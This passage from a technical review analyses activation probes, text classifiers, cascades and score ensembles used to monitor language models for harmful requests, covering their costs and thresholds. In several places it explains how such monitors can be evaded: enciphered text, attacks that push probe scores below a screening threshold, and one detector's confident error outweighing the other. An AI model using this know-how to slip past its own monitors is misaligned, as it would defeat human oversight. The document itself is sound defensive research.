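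The refusal rates in this comparison are too low because the researchers identified refusals by searching for standard phrases. They had a language model check 135 replies to harmful prompts where the reply contained none of these phrases, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in different words. Correcting the labels would make the end-of-request monitors look worse compared with the refusals. Because so few of the checked replies gave harmful help, many of the prompts the monitors missed would have done little damage, so these results don't measure how much harmful help a monitor would catch.

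A monitor can be worth running even if it catches no more harmful prompts on its own than the model's refusals do, because an operator would use both and the monitor can flag harmful prompts that the model answers. Just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged about 18% of the harmful prompts that the model went on to answer. Combining it with the refusals would raise the share of harmful prompts caught from 32% to roughly $0.32+0.68\times0.18=44\%$, with some additional false alarms.

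Unlike the probes Mishra and colleagues tested, the CBRN probes described earlier combine scores from many tokens and can read the answer as well as the prompt. These differences could affect how faithful the probes are, so Mishra and colleagues' results don't settle that question for the CBRN probes.

### Asking the model to classify the request

The suffix that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added to prompts had no clear benefit in their biology tests, but a similar instruction can help on unfamiliar attacks. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested this with 13 public datasets, always leaving the test dataset out of training. Their instruction asked the model to start its response by classifying the input. Adding it raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 points on Gemma 4 12B, and 0.6 points on Qwen3.5 9B, where the probes already scored very high.

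On Llama and Gemma, the labels "A" and "B" worked about as well in the classification instruction as "malicious" and "benign". The instruction's vocabulary therefore can't explain the gain, which seems to come from the model preparing to classify. Naming the real classes did help at a false positive rate of 1%. Some of the benefit may come from having any instruction at all. In 38 of 52 comparisons, the classification instructions did better than one that only asked the model to read carefully. David and Fomin don't claim that the resulting probes detect harm itself.

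The instruction also helped probes that combine scores from many tokens, by 0.4 to 4.5 points on average. An operator would have to weigh these gains against the extra tokens the instruction adds.

### Reusing a probe after the model changes

A model's successor may have activations similar enough for the old probe to keep working. To test this, Tsatsos applied the XSTest probes unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's own chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation (here, further training on text written by a stronger model).

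Tsatsos also measured the "safety direction", which points from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one. It rotated by 17° to 35° between the original models and their successors, but the probes' AUROCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

Some geometry makes this less surprising. Suppose the safe and unsafe activations form two round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, with centers $d'$ standard deviations apart. Then

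$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the safety direction rotates by an angle $\theta$, the old probe sees a separation of only $d'\cos\theta$. On the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.93, which corresponds to $d'=2.09$. A rotation of 35° would reduce the separation to 1.71 and the AUROC to about 0.89. The old probe actually reached 0.90, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect its score.

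The loss could be much larger at a strict threshold. In the same Gaussian model, this rotation would cut the true-positive rate from about 16% to 8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. So stable AUROCs don't show that an old probe is good enough for production.

The default threshold also produced more false positives on the distilled models, where the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmful-sounding but benign prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the original models. The size of the rotation doesn't reliably predict whether a probe still works. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by comparable amounts. An operator who updates a model can try the old probe before training a new one, but should test it directly on the updated model and set a new threshold.

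### Harmful content in enciphered text

The strongest evidence that a probe can look past surface wording comes from enciphered text. He and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary text and then fine-tuned the model to read text in five ciphers. Before the fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC on enciphered text was only about 0.60, not far above chance. Afterwards, the same probe reached up to 0.989 without any retraining, compared with 0.999 on plain text. (The paper's abstract says "over" 98.85%, but its introduction gives this figure as the maximum.)

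The enciphered texts contain none of the usual trigger words in readable form, so the probe can't have been matching their spelling. Its poor performance before the fine-tuning also shows that superficial patterns in the ciphertext weren't enough. But the probe could still be detecting topic rather than harm. Once the model can decipher "anthrax", it may represent the word much as it does in plain text, in which case a probe that reacts to every mention of anthrax would work on enciphered text too.

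The result is useful to an operator either way. A separate text classifier can't judge a message in a cipher it hasn't learned, but the probe here benefited automatically when the protected model learned to read one.

According to He and colleagues, their probe still performs worse on professional conversations full of technical terms, especially long ones, even with the new training rule. Such a conversation can produce many suspicious windows in a row, so requiring several of them before flagging does less to prevent false flags.

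A text classifier may also mistake harmful-sounding words for harm. In the chemistry tests, whose harmless examples came largely from scientific datasets, a fine-tuned classifier had a log-space AUROC of 66%, about 10 points below the probe's. In biology, the two were almost equal on Llama, at about 82%.

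## Using the probe to decide which cases the classifier sees

An operator can combine a probe with an LLM-based text classifier in a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and the classifier runs only on those the probe flags as suspicious, so the operator pays for the classifier on only a small share of traffic.

### One threshold or two

The simplest cascade has one threshold. If the probe's score is below it, the system clears the exchange. If the score is above it, the system escalates the exchange to the classifier, which makes the decision. A cascade with two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$, also lets the probe flag an exchange by itself when its score $s$ is very high:

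$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{clear} & \text{if } s\le t_0\\ \text{ask the classifier} & \text{if } t_0<s<t_1\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s\ge t_1\end{cases}$$

With one threshold, a harmless exchange causes a false alarm only if both detectors wrongly flag it. With two, the probe flags exchanges that score above $t_1$ without calling the classifier. This can catch harmful exchanges that the classifier would have missed, such as ones in a cipher that only the protected model can read, but the classifier doesn't check the probe's false alarms above $t_1$. The upper threshold saves very little compute on ordinary traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 scores above $t_1$, it saves one classifier call per 10,000 exchanges.

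Screening is easier than detection because escalating a harmless exchange only uses some extra compute and perhaps adds a short delay. A probe that flags 5% of ordinary traffic would be unusable alone but can work well as a screen. A screen doesn't have to judge harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks only whether content is about biology, and a more compute-intensive model examines the content it flags. Reacting to every mention of anthrax is a serious fault in a stand-alone detector, but in a screen like this it mostly just adds compute. Attackers can get past a topic screen by disguising the topic. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

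### What a cascade costs

If screening one exchange costs $C_1$, the classifier costs $C_2$, and the screen escalates a share $f$ of exchanges, the average cost per exchange is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate $f$ from harmless texts only, because harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

Anthropic has built two cascades whose second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. One first screens traffic with a text classifier about a third as large, and the other with a linear probe. Compute in the table is relative to running the Haiku classifier on all traffic, which is set to 1.

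| Screen | Cost of screening | Share escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Smaller text classifier | 0.33 | about 10% | 0.43 |
| Linear probe | about 0 | about 5.5% | 0.055 |

The probe cascade uses about one-eighth as much compute as the text-only one, which matches the reduction that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports. Most of the saving comes from screening without extra compute rather than from escalating fewer cases. A screen that needed no extra compute and escalated 10% of cases would reduce total compute from 0.43 to 0.10. Lowering the smaller text classifier's escalation rate to 5.5% would reduce it only to 0.39.

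The same paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with Anthropic's earlier single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of it. The text-only cascade already used 5.4 times less compute than that classifier. Of that saving, a factor of 3 came from a newer and better optimized Haiku classifier, and a factor of a little under 2 came from the text screen. Replacing the text screen with a probe accounts for the remaining factor of about 8.

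The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length, but they may well be longer, since long texts set off more false alarms. If they were twice as long as average, the figure for the probe cascade would be about 0.11 instead of 0.055. An operator can account for this by measuring the escalated share in tokens.

### The 2025 experiment

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested one-threshold cascades on their prompts about biological weapons. The second stage was always a fine-tuned classifier as large as the protected model, which would roughly double the compute if it ran on every prompt. They tried different detectors as the first stage and varied how many prompts each one passed on.

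The best screens were the moving-average probe and the classifier made by retraining a copy of the protected model's last layer. With either one, the cascade used less than a tenth of the large classifier's compute without a significant loss in performance. The probe was the better screen when the budget was under 5% of the large classifier's compute, because it leaves more of the budget for escalating prompts. By the researchers' illustrative figures, the probe uses 0.1% of the large classifier's compute, so on a 5% budget it can escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts. The retrained layer uses 4.25%, which leaves enough to escalate only 0.75%.

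Cutting such a large classifier's compute tenfold can still leave an overhead of nearly 10% of the protected model's compute. The overhead would probably be lower in practice, since ordinary traffic has fewer borderline cases than the test prompts.

In some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The probe can only remove flags the classifier would have raised, but this can help because some of those flags are false alarms. Suppose the classifier alone flags 950 of 1,000 harmful texts and 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. A probe with a low threshold might clear 5 of the flagged harmful texts and 40 of the flagged harmless ones. The true-positive rate falls from 95% to 94.5%, but the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.6%. The operator can then lower the classifier's threshold until the false-positive rate is back at 1%. If this catches more than 5 additional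 harmful texts, the cascade beats the classifier alone.

The gain depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), which is about using language models to find security holes, works out the case in which the two stages err independently once the true label is fixed. The rates then multiply:

$$\text{TPR}=\text{TPR}_1\times\text{TPR}_2,\qquad \text{FPR}=\text{FPR}_1\times\text{FPR}_2$$

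If a probe escalates 99% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones to a classifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, and their errors are independent, the cascade has a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 0.1%. If the classifier instead repeats every mistake the probe makes, it adds nothing. A probe and a text classifier trained on similar examples will share some mistakes, for instance on harmless texts full of toxin names, so a real cascade gains less than it would with independent errors. The gain in the 2025 experiment was small and was measured on a fixed set of prompts. The researchers warn that it may disappear against attackers who can find texts that the probe reliably clears.

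### Escalating the cases nearest the middle

Another rule is to send the classifier the cases the probe is least certain about. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested this rule on conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as those where a user seeks medical advice. Their probe read one middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B. It weighted tokens by a learned measure of relevance, so it was not strictly linear.

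The researchers ranked all the conversations by probe score, sent the $k$% nearest the median to an LLM, and averaged the two scores for those. The rest kept the probe's score. They selected conversations near the median rather than near a probability of 50% because the probe's probabilities were poorly calibrated. They also tried sending the LLM the conversations with the highest or the lowest scores, and replacing the probe's score with the LLM's instead of averaging, but selecting near the median and averaging worked most consistently.

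For most of the LLMs, the cascade reached a given average AUROC with a third to a half of the compute that the LLM needed alone. For example, a cascade that sent 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did as well as that model alone on all of them. The exception was the strongest LLM, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, which the cascade never beat, though it came close with much less compute. Adding a very weak LLM as the second stage, a prompted Gemma 3 1B, made the results much worse than the probe's alone.

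The median rule would fail badly on real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between the classes. If 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, the median exchange is harmless. Escalating the middle 10% would send the classifier the exchanges between the 45th and 55th percentiles, and the harmful ones, which should have some of the highest scores, would never reach it. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the rule in deployment because a real system would use the probe to flag conversations for further processing, not to produce a final label.

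At an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best LLM caught 55%. They conclude that neither could be used alone to act on users' conversations, and suggest running the probe as a screen at FPRs of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more. By the cost formula, screening at those rates would reduce the classifier's cost only by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

### Google DeepMind's cascade

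*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests the two-threshold rule on prompts about cyberattacks, with a probe in front of a prompted Gemini model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade's weighted error was lower than the 2.04% for Flash alone.

The paper also states that a cascade of the probe and Flash beats Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. If prompts are of similar length, this can't be the same setting as the one that sends 8% of prompts to Flash, because that would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone. A fiftieth would mean sending about 2%. Perhaps the cascade already beats Flash at 2% and reaches its lowest error at 8%, although an appendix says the lowest error comes from sending about 3%. Either way, the cascade is much cheaper than Flash alone.

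The evidence that it is more accurate is weak. The researchers say that most of the confidence intervals overlap, and they found the best point on the curve by looking at test results, which slightly favors the cascade. The intervals are also rough. To calculate them, the researchers approximate the cascade's error as

$$(1-f)\times\text{probe error}+f\times\text{LLM error}$$

which treats the escalated prompts as a random sample. With errors of 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash, and $f$ at 8%, this gives 2.59%, worse than Flash. A cascade can do better than this only by escalating the prompts that the probe is most likely to get wrong, and the approximation ignores that selection.

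For cases that were hard for the probe, Flash was a better second stage than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers left Pro's reasoning tokens out of its cost.

### How to choose the two thresholds

The simplest method starts from the probe's usual decision threshold and escalates everything within a fixed distance on either side. Google DeepMind's researchers improve on this by choosing the two thresholds separately on validation data. They begin with a policy that sends every prompt to the LLM, then hand prompts over to the probe from both ends of its ranking. The added error from letting the probe clear the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts is

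$$L(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_i^{-}-\ell_i^{\text{LLM}}\right)$$

where $\ell_i^{-}$ is the loss if the probe clears prompt $i$ and $\ell_i^{\text{LLM}}$ is the loss from the LLM's answer. A similar sum $R(k)$ gives the added error from flagging the $k$ highest-scoring prompts outright. Either sum can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the LLM is wrong.

The example below has ten prompts, ordered by probe score. Every error counts as 1, and the LLM makes one mistake.

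| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful? | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LLM's answer | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |

Clearing prompts 1 to 4 removes the LLM's false alarm on prompt 2, so $L(4)=-1$. Flagging prompts 9 and 10 adds no error. The LLM then reads only prompts 5 to 8, and the cascade makes no mistakes, one fewer than the LLM alone. Clearing prompts 5 and 6 as well would save two more calls but miss one attack. At each step, the method clears or flags prompts at whichever end of the ranking adds the least error per call saved, which gives the lowest error available for each number of LLM calls.

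When a budget falls between those of two pairs of thresholds, the operator can choose randomly between the pairs. The setting with the lowest error never needs this. The researchers see that as an advantage, because random choice would let an attacker who can resend a prompt eventually get the more lenient pair.

The result depends on how the operator weights the two kinds of error. A larger weight on missed attacks would lower $t_0$ and send more prompts to the LLM.

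### What the probe clears, the classifier never sees

The main weakness of a cascade is that the classifier can't correct the probe's misses. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which uses a language model to check the output of a website security scanner, likewise notes that the cascade can't find more than the scanner does. If a probe escalates 90% of harmful texts and the classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 90%. An upper threshold doesn't help, since harmful texts that score below $t_0$ still get through.

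At its own decision threshold, Google DeepMind's selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. If the probe passed only the cases it flagged at that threshold to Flash, Flash could catch at most 58% of these attacks, compared with 79% when it runs alone.

The screening threshold is usually set much lower than the probe would need as a stand-alone detector. For the text-only cascade, *Constitutional Classifiers++* set the first threshold so that the screen escalated the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. It set the second so that the Haiku classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat, which represents ordinary traffic.

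A lower threshold uses more compute. The table shows this trade-off under the Gaussian model from the previous section, assuming the classifier catches 95% of the harmful texts it sees. The probe scores harmful texts 3.5 standard deviations above harmless ones on average (an AUROC of 0.993). The last column gives the escalation rate when a jailbreak lowers the probe's scores by 2 standard deviations.

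| Harmless texts escalated (roughly the cost) | Harmful texts escalated | Harmful texts caught by the cascade | Harmful texts escalated after the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 65.9% | 62.6% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 20.4% |
| 5.5% | 97.1% | 92.3% | 46.1% |
| 10% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 58.6% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 94.6% | 74.5% |

Raising the escalated share from 5.5% to 20% nearly quadruples the cost and catches only 2.3 percentage points more of the ordinary harmful texts. Against the jailbreak, the same change raises the share of harmful texts that reach the classifier from 46% to 75%. A test on a fixed set of examples can therefore make a high threshold look like a good choice even though it leaves the system exposed to new attacks.

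In tests on existing jailbreaks, a cascade of a probe and the Haiku classifier beat the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute, which corresponds to escalating about 1% of exchanges. It did better partly because it averaged the two scores for escalated exchanges. The production system escalates 5.5% of exchanges, so it uses about 18 times less compute than running the classifier on everything. Its higher escalation rate may be partly a deliberate safety margin, though production traffic may also contain more exchanges that get high probe scores.

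To set the threshold, an operator also needs harmful examples. By the same formula as for false alarms, the operator needs 299 independent ones to be 95% confident that a threshold at their lowest score misses at most 1% of similar harmful texts. This bound doesn't apply to new kinds of attack.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues worry most about new attacks. An attacker who can get the weaker detector to give a harmful prompt a very low score doesn't have to fool the stronger one, and can reuse the same trick for every question. Probes may be especially exposed because they use the activations of the model under attack. McKenzie and colleagues point to earlier work in which attacks aimed directly at activations defeated probes, although such attacks often require access to the model's internals. With a low threshold, the probe can still send the classifier a harmful prompt that has been made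 to look somewhat less suspicious, but not one that has been made to look like ordinary traffic.

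## Averaging the two scores, and why this can beat either detector

An ensemble averages the two detectors' scores and compares the average with a single threshold, whereas a cascade with one threshold uses the scores one at a time. If the probe gives an exchange a logit of +3 and the classifier gives it −1, the ensemble's logit is +1. The ensemble can perform much better than either detector alone.

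### How averaging reduces noise

A detector's score depends partly on how harmful a text is and partly on noise, which comes from things unrelated to harm, such as an odd format or a rare technical word. If the noise raises one detector's score and lowers the other's, some of it cancels in the average.

Suppose the noise in each detector has variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between the two is $\rho$. The variance of the average is

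$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{z_1+z_2}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2+2\rho\sigma^2}{4}=\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

The average has the same variance as either score when $\rho=1$, and half that variance when $\rho=0$. Averaging doesn't change the distance between the mean harmful and mean harmless scores, so lower variance makes the two groups overlap less.

For example, suppose the noise is normally distributed with $\sigma=1$, and harmless texts have a mean score of 0 and harmful texts a mean of 4.5. An FPR of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, so a single detector misses the 7.9% of harmful texts that score more than 1.41 below their mean.

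If $\rho=0.5$, the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.75}=0.866$, so the threshold can drop to $3.09\times0.866=2.68$ with no change in the FPR. The ensemble misses a harmful text only if its average score falls at least 1.82 below the mean. That is 2.11 of the new, smaller standard deviations, and it happens to 1.8% of harmful texts. In general, the miss rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(3.09-\frac{4.5}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}}\right)$$

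| Correlation ρ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts missed | 7.9% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

Averaging the scores of two detectors barely improves on using one when the detectors have a correlation of 0.9, but it removes more than three quarters of the misses when the correlation is 0.5.

Averaging also does better than voting in this model. With uncorrelated noise and the combined FPR held at 0.1%, flagging a text when either detector flags it misses 1.3% of harmful texts, and requiring both flags misses 0.8%. Averaging misses 0.05%, because it uses how high each score is and not only whether it crossed a threshold.

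Attackers can exploit averaging because one detector's confident mistake can outweigh the other's correct score. Suppose a harmful message in an unfamiliar cipher gets +5 from the probe and −8 from the text classifier. The average is −1.5, so an ensemble with a threshold of 0 clears the message, while a rule that flags a message when either detector does would have caught it.

### Why the average uses logits

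Logits add up in a way that probabilities don't. If both detectors are well calibrated and their evidence is independent once the true label is fixed, the correct combined logit is

$$z_{\text{combined}}=z_1+z_2-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful texts in the data used for calibration. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the last term is zero. The average is half the sum of the logits, so it ranks texts in the same order as the correct formula, and the choice of threshold takes care of the rest.

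Averaging probabilities would discard information at the top of the range. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% differ by about one percentage point, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2. Detectors with very low false positive rates often have to distinguish between scores in this range.

### When a weaker partner helps

The detectors in the example were equally good. For unequal ones, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be their separations, meaning the distance between the harmful and harmless means in units of each detector's own noise. After rescaling both scores to unit variance, the best weights are

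$$w_1\propto\delta_1-\rho\,\delta_2,\qquad w_2\propto\delta_2-\rho\,\delta_1$$

and the separation of the best ensemble is given by

$$\delta^2=\delta_1^2+\frac{(\delta_2-\rho\,\delta_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second detector therefore adds nothing if $\delta_2=\rho\,\delta_1$. Adding random numbers to the first detector's scores would produce a noisy copy with exactly this separation, where $\rho$ is the copy's correlation with the original. To help, the second detector needs a larger separation than a noisy copy with the same correlation, so a low correlation alone isn't enough.

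If $\delta_2$ is below $\rho\,\delta_1$, the best weight on the second score is negative. Subtracting that score helps mainly by removing some of the noise that both detectors share. A negative weight is risky, though, because an attacker could lower the ensemble's score by raising the second detector's.

The next table shows the detector from the example combined with different partners. Used alone, that detector misses 7.9% of harmful texts, while the weaker partner, which has a separation of 3.15, misses 48%.

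| Partner's misses alone | Correlation | Ensemble misses, equal weights | Ensemble misses, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 0.9 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 7.9% | 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 48% | 0.7 | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| 48% | 0.3 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 48% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

A second detector that misses almost half of the harmful texts can help more than one as good as the first, if its noise is different enough from the first detector's. But if the correlation between their noise is 0.7, the weaker detector is no better than a noisy copy of the first, and giving it equal weight nearly doubles the misses. Something similar may explain why McKenzie and colleagues got much worse results from averaging their probe's scores with those of a very weak prompted model than from the probe alone.

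*Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) gives a well-known condition for an ensemble to beat all its members: they must be accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning they make different errors. This condition isn't sufficient for a pair of detectors with averaged scores. The weaker detector in the third row of the table meets both requirements, yet it adds nothing even with the best weights. *Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, a chapter in a textbook on combining classifiers, puts more emphasis on the trade-off between accuracy and diversity. It notes that diversity alone doesn't determine an ensemble's performance, and that giving up some individual accuracy for more diversity can improve the ensemble.

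### The ensemble experiment

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested ensembles on the roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges that it had used to compare single detectors. The detectors were the all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small text classifier. For each pair, the researchers computed

$$z_{\text{ensemble}}=\alpha z_1+(1-\alpha)z_2$$

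and chose the $\alpha$ that gave the lowest attack success rate. They set every ensemble's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, as they had for the single detectors.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either one alone. Pairing the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though it costs about a third more than running the Haiku classifier with the probe.

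The paper gives the ensembles' attack success rates only in a chart, but we can use the normal model to estimate how large a gain is plausible. The probe alone misses roughly 100 of the exchanges. If the Haiku classifier missed as many, averaging the two scores would miss about 69 at a correlation of 0.9, 29 at 0.7 and 9 at 0.5. A moderate difference in correlation could therefore explain why one pair did much better than the other.

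To test this explanation, the researchers measured Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two detectors rank the same texts. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, and it doesn't depend on the scale of each detector's logits. On the red-team exchanges, the correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was lower than the correlation between the two text classifiers. All three detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so differences in training examples are unlikely to explain the lower correlation.

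Equal weights were close to optimal for the probe and the Haiku classifier. Anthropic's production system uses 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. These weights may not suit other systems, because they apply to raw logits. If one detector's logits were spread twice as widely as the other's, equal weights would give that detector twice the influence.

### Averaging at a hundredth of the compute

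Averaging the scores on all traffic requires running the text classifier on all traffic. The cascade that beat the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of its compute avoids this by averaging the two logits only when the probe's score crosses a routing threshold. Otherwise, it uses the probe's score alone.

A system can beat a classifier that it rarely runs. In the earlier example, the probe and the classifier each miss 7.9% of harmful texts alone, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the system runs the classifier only on texts with probe scores above 2.33, which includes 1% of harmless texts. Only 1.5% of harmful texts fall below this threshold, and averaging misses at most another 1.8%. The system therefore misses at most about 3.3% of harmful texts, compared with 7.9% for the classifier alone. Its FPR is at most 0.1%, because it can only flag harmless texts that the full ensemble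 would also flag.

This works only if the probe alone is nearly as good as the classifier. If the probe were the weaker partner from the table, the same routing threshold would keep about 20% of harmful texts from reaching the classifier.

### How well the correlation explains the gain

The researchers chose $\alpha$ using the same exchanges on which they reported results, which usually makes results look too good. The effect is probably small here because they tuned only one number per pair, and equal weights, which need no tuning, did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. Under the normal model, the exact weights also matter little for two equally good detectors. At a correlation of 0.5, moving from equal weights to 0.55 and 0.45 leaves the miss rate at 1.8%, and moving to 0.7 and 0.3 raises it only to 2.4%.

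A larger problem is that the two ensembles differ in more than their correlation. The probe alone also beat the extra-small classifier alone, so it would be a better partner for the Haiku classifier even if the correlations were equal. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.7, a partner with the same separation of 4.5 lowers the miss rate from 7.9% to 3.7%. A partner with a separation of 4.0 lowers it only to 5.9%, about half the gain. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the probe's accuracy from the benefit of its different errors.

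The rank correlation is also an indirect measure of whether two detectors make the same errors. It covers all 7,000 exchanges, and each of the better detectors catches more than 98% of them. Two detectors could rank the easily caught exchanges quite differently and still miss the same 100. A direct check would count the exchanges that both the probe and the Haiku classifier miss, but the paper doesn't report this number.

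The attacks may have affected the correlation. A trick that red-teamers found against one text classifier is likely to lower another's score too, which would make the text classifiers' scores more similar to each other than to the probe's. Attackers who faced the ensemble would look for texts that get low scores from both detectors, which could raise the correlation, but only live red-teaming can test this.

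### Correlation on harmless texts

The derivation assumed the same correlation for harmful and harmless texts. If the correlations differ, the one on harmless texts determines how far the threshold can drop, and the one on harmful texts determines how many of them still fall below it. The table gives the miss rates for two detectors with a separation of 4.5.

| | ρ = 0.9 on harmful texts | ρ = 0.5 on harmful texts |
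|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 on harmless texts | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| ρ = 0.5 on harmless texts | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Lowering the correlation on harmless texts alone halves the misses, while lowering it on harmful texts alone removes only about a third of them. Harmless texts matter more because the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations from their mean, so reducing their noise moves the threshold a lot.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the correlation between the two scores only for jailbreak attempts, not for harmless conversations, where it probably matters more for explaining why averaging helps. This omission doesn't cast doubt on the ensemble's lower attack success rate, because the researchers set each ensemble's threshold on WildChat, so the threshold already reflects any correlation on harmless conversations.

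An operator can check how often the two detectors make the same mistake by counting the harmless conversations that both flag. Suppose each detector flags 100 of 100,000 harmless conversations. If the scores are normally distributed, about 5 conversations should be flagged by both when the scores have a correlation of 0.5, and about 44 when the correlation is 0.9. The count is more informative than a correlation over all harmless traffic because real scores may not be normal. For example, a probe and a text classifier could score cooking and travel questions differently, though neither would ever flag them, and still both flag the few harmless conversations full of toxin names.

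These conversations are a particular concern because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Averaging might reduce the problem if the classifier scores them low, or it might make the ensemble worse for scientists than the classifier alone. The researchers don't report how often the ensemble flags them.

### Size as a rival explanation

Anthropic describes the probe and the text classifier as complementary, with each detecting things that the other can't. This overstates the classifier's limits, because the activations add no information to the full text. The experiment doesn't establish the weaker claim that activations contain useful information that text classifiers of this kind tend to miss, because the probe and the classifiers also differ in the model they are built on.

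The probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4, which is larger than the models behind the two text classifiers. Sonnet 4 may therefore recognize an obscure chemical procedure or an elaborate disguise that the smaller models miss. If so, the probe's errors would differ from the classifiers' because of Sonnet 4's capabilities, and averaging in any other detector built on Sonnet 4 might bring the same gain.

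The 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. They retrained only the last layer of a large model as a classifier. Its loss on data like the training set was as high as that of much smaller classifiers, but on unfamiliar attacks it did far better than they did and came close to the fully retrained large model. The researchers suggest that the larger underlying model helped it generalize. A linear probe on a large model could benefit in the same way.

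The missing control is a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. Averaging its score with the Haiku classifier's would show whether a text classifier built on the larger model can bring the same gain as the probe. A further test would average the Sonnet 4 classifier's score with the probe's. If this average clearly beat the Sonnet 4 classifier alone, model size couldn't explain the gain, because both detectors would use the same model.

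The researchers already had such a classifier, which produced the probe's soft labels, but they didn't include it in the ensemble comparison. Another possible explanation is that the probe learned some of the larger classifier's judgments from those labels, which indirectly helped the ensemble. Hard labels worked about as well for the probe alone, which counts against this explanation, but the paper doesn't report results for an ensemble with a probe trained on hard labels.

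The reason for the gain may not matter much to an operator with a large protected model, because a probe takes far less compute than any other way of using that model. It matters more to an operator with a small protected model and a larger text classifier. If the gain comes from the probed model's size, a probe on the small model would add little to that classifier.

### Different errors from the same model

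Two other results suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. The cascades that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested sometimes beat their second stage used alone, even though that stage was a fine-tuned version of the same large model that the probe reads. Those cascades didn't average scores, and the researchers suggested that using the first-stage score in the final decision could improve the results further. The gain over the second stage was small, and they report it for cascades in general, including those whose first stage wasn't a probe.

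Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a much larger difference. The selected probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of the text classifiers is the same model with a prompt, but the two detectors are good at catching different attacks.

| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% |
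| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.64% | 33.87% |
| Same probe with MultiMax scoring | 3.58% | 22.97% |

The selected probe is better than Flash on one kind of attack and worse on the other. The choice of threshold can't explain this, because lowering the probe's threshold would reduce its misses on both kinds and raising it would increase both. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the difference on the stories, since the published percentages are consistent with 183 misses for the probe and 89 for Flash out of 431 rewritten attacks.

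The difference in training is a more plausible explanation, since only the probe was trained on labelled examples of cyberattack requests. A fine-tuned version of Flash might make errors more like the probe's. The selected probe also isn't linear, and the attacks don't involve CBRN weapons.

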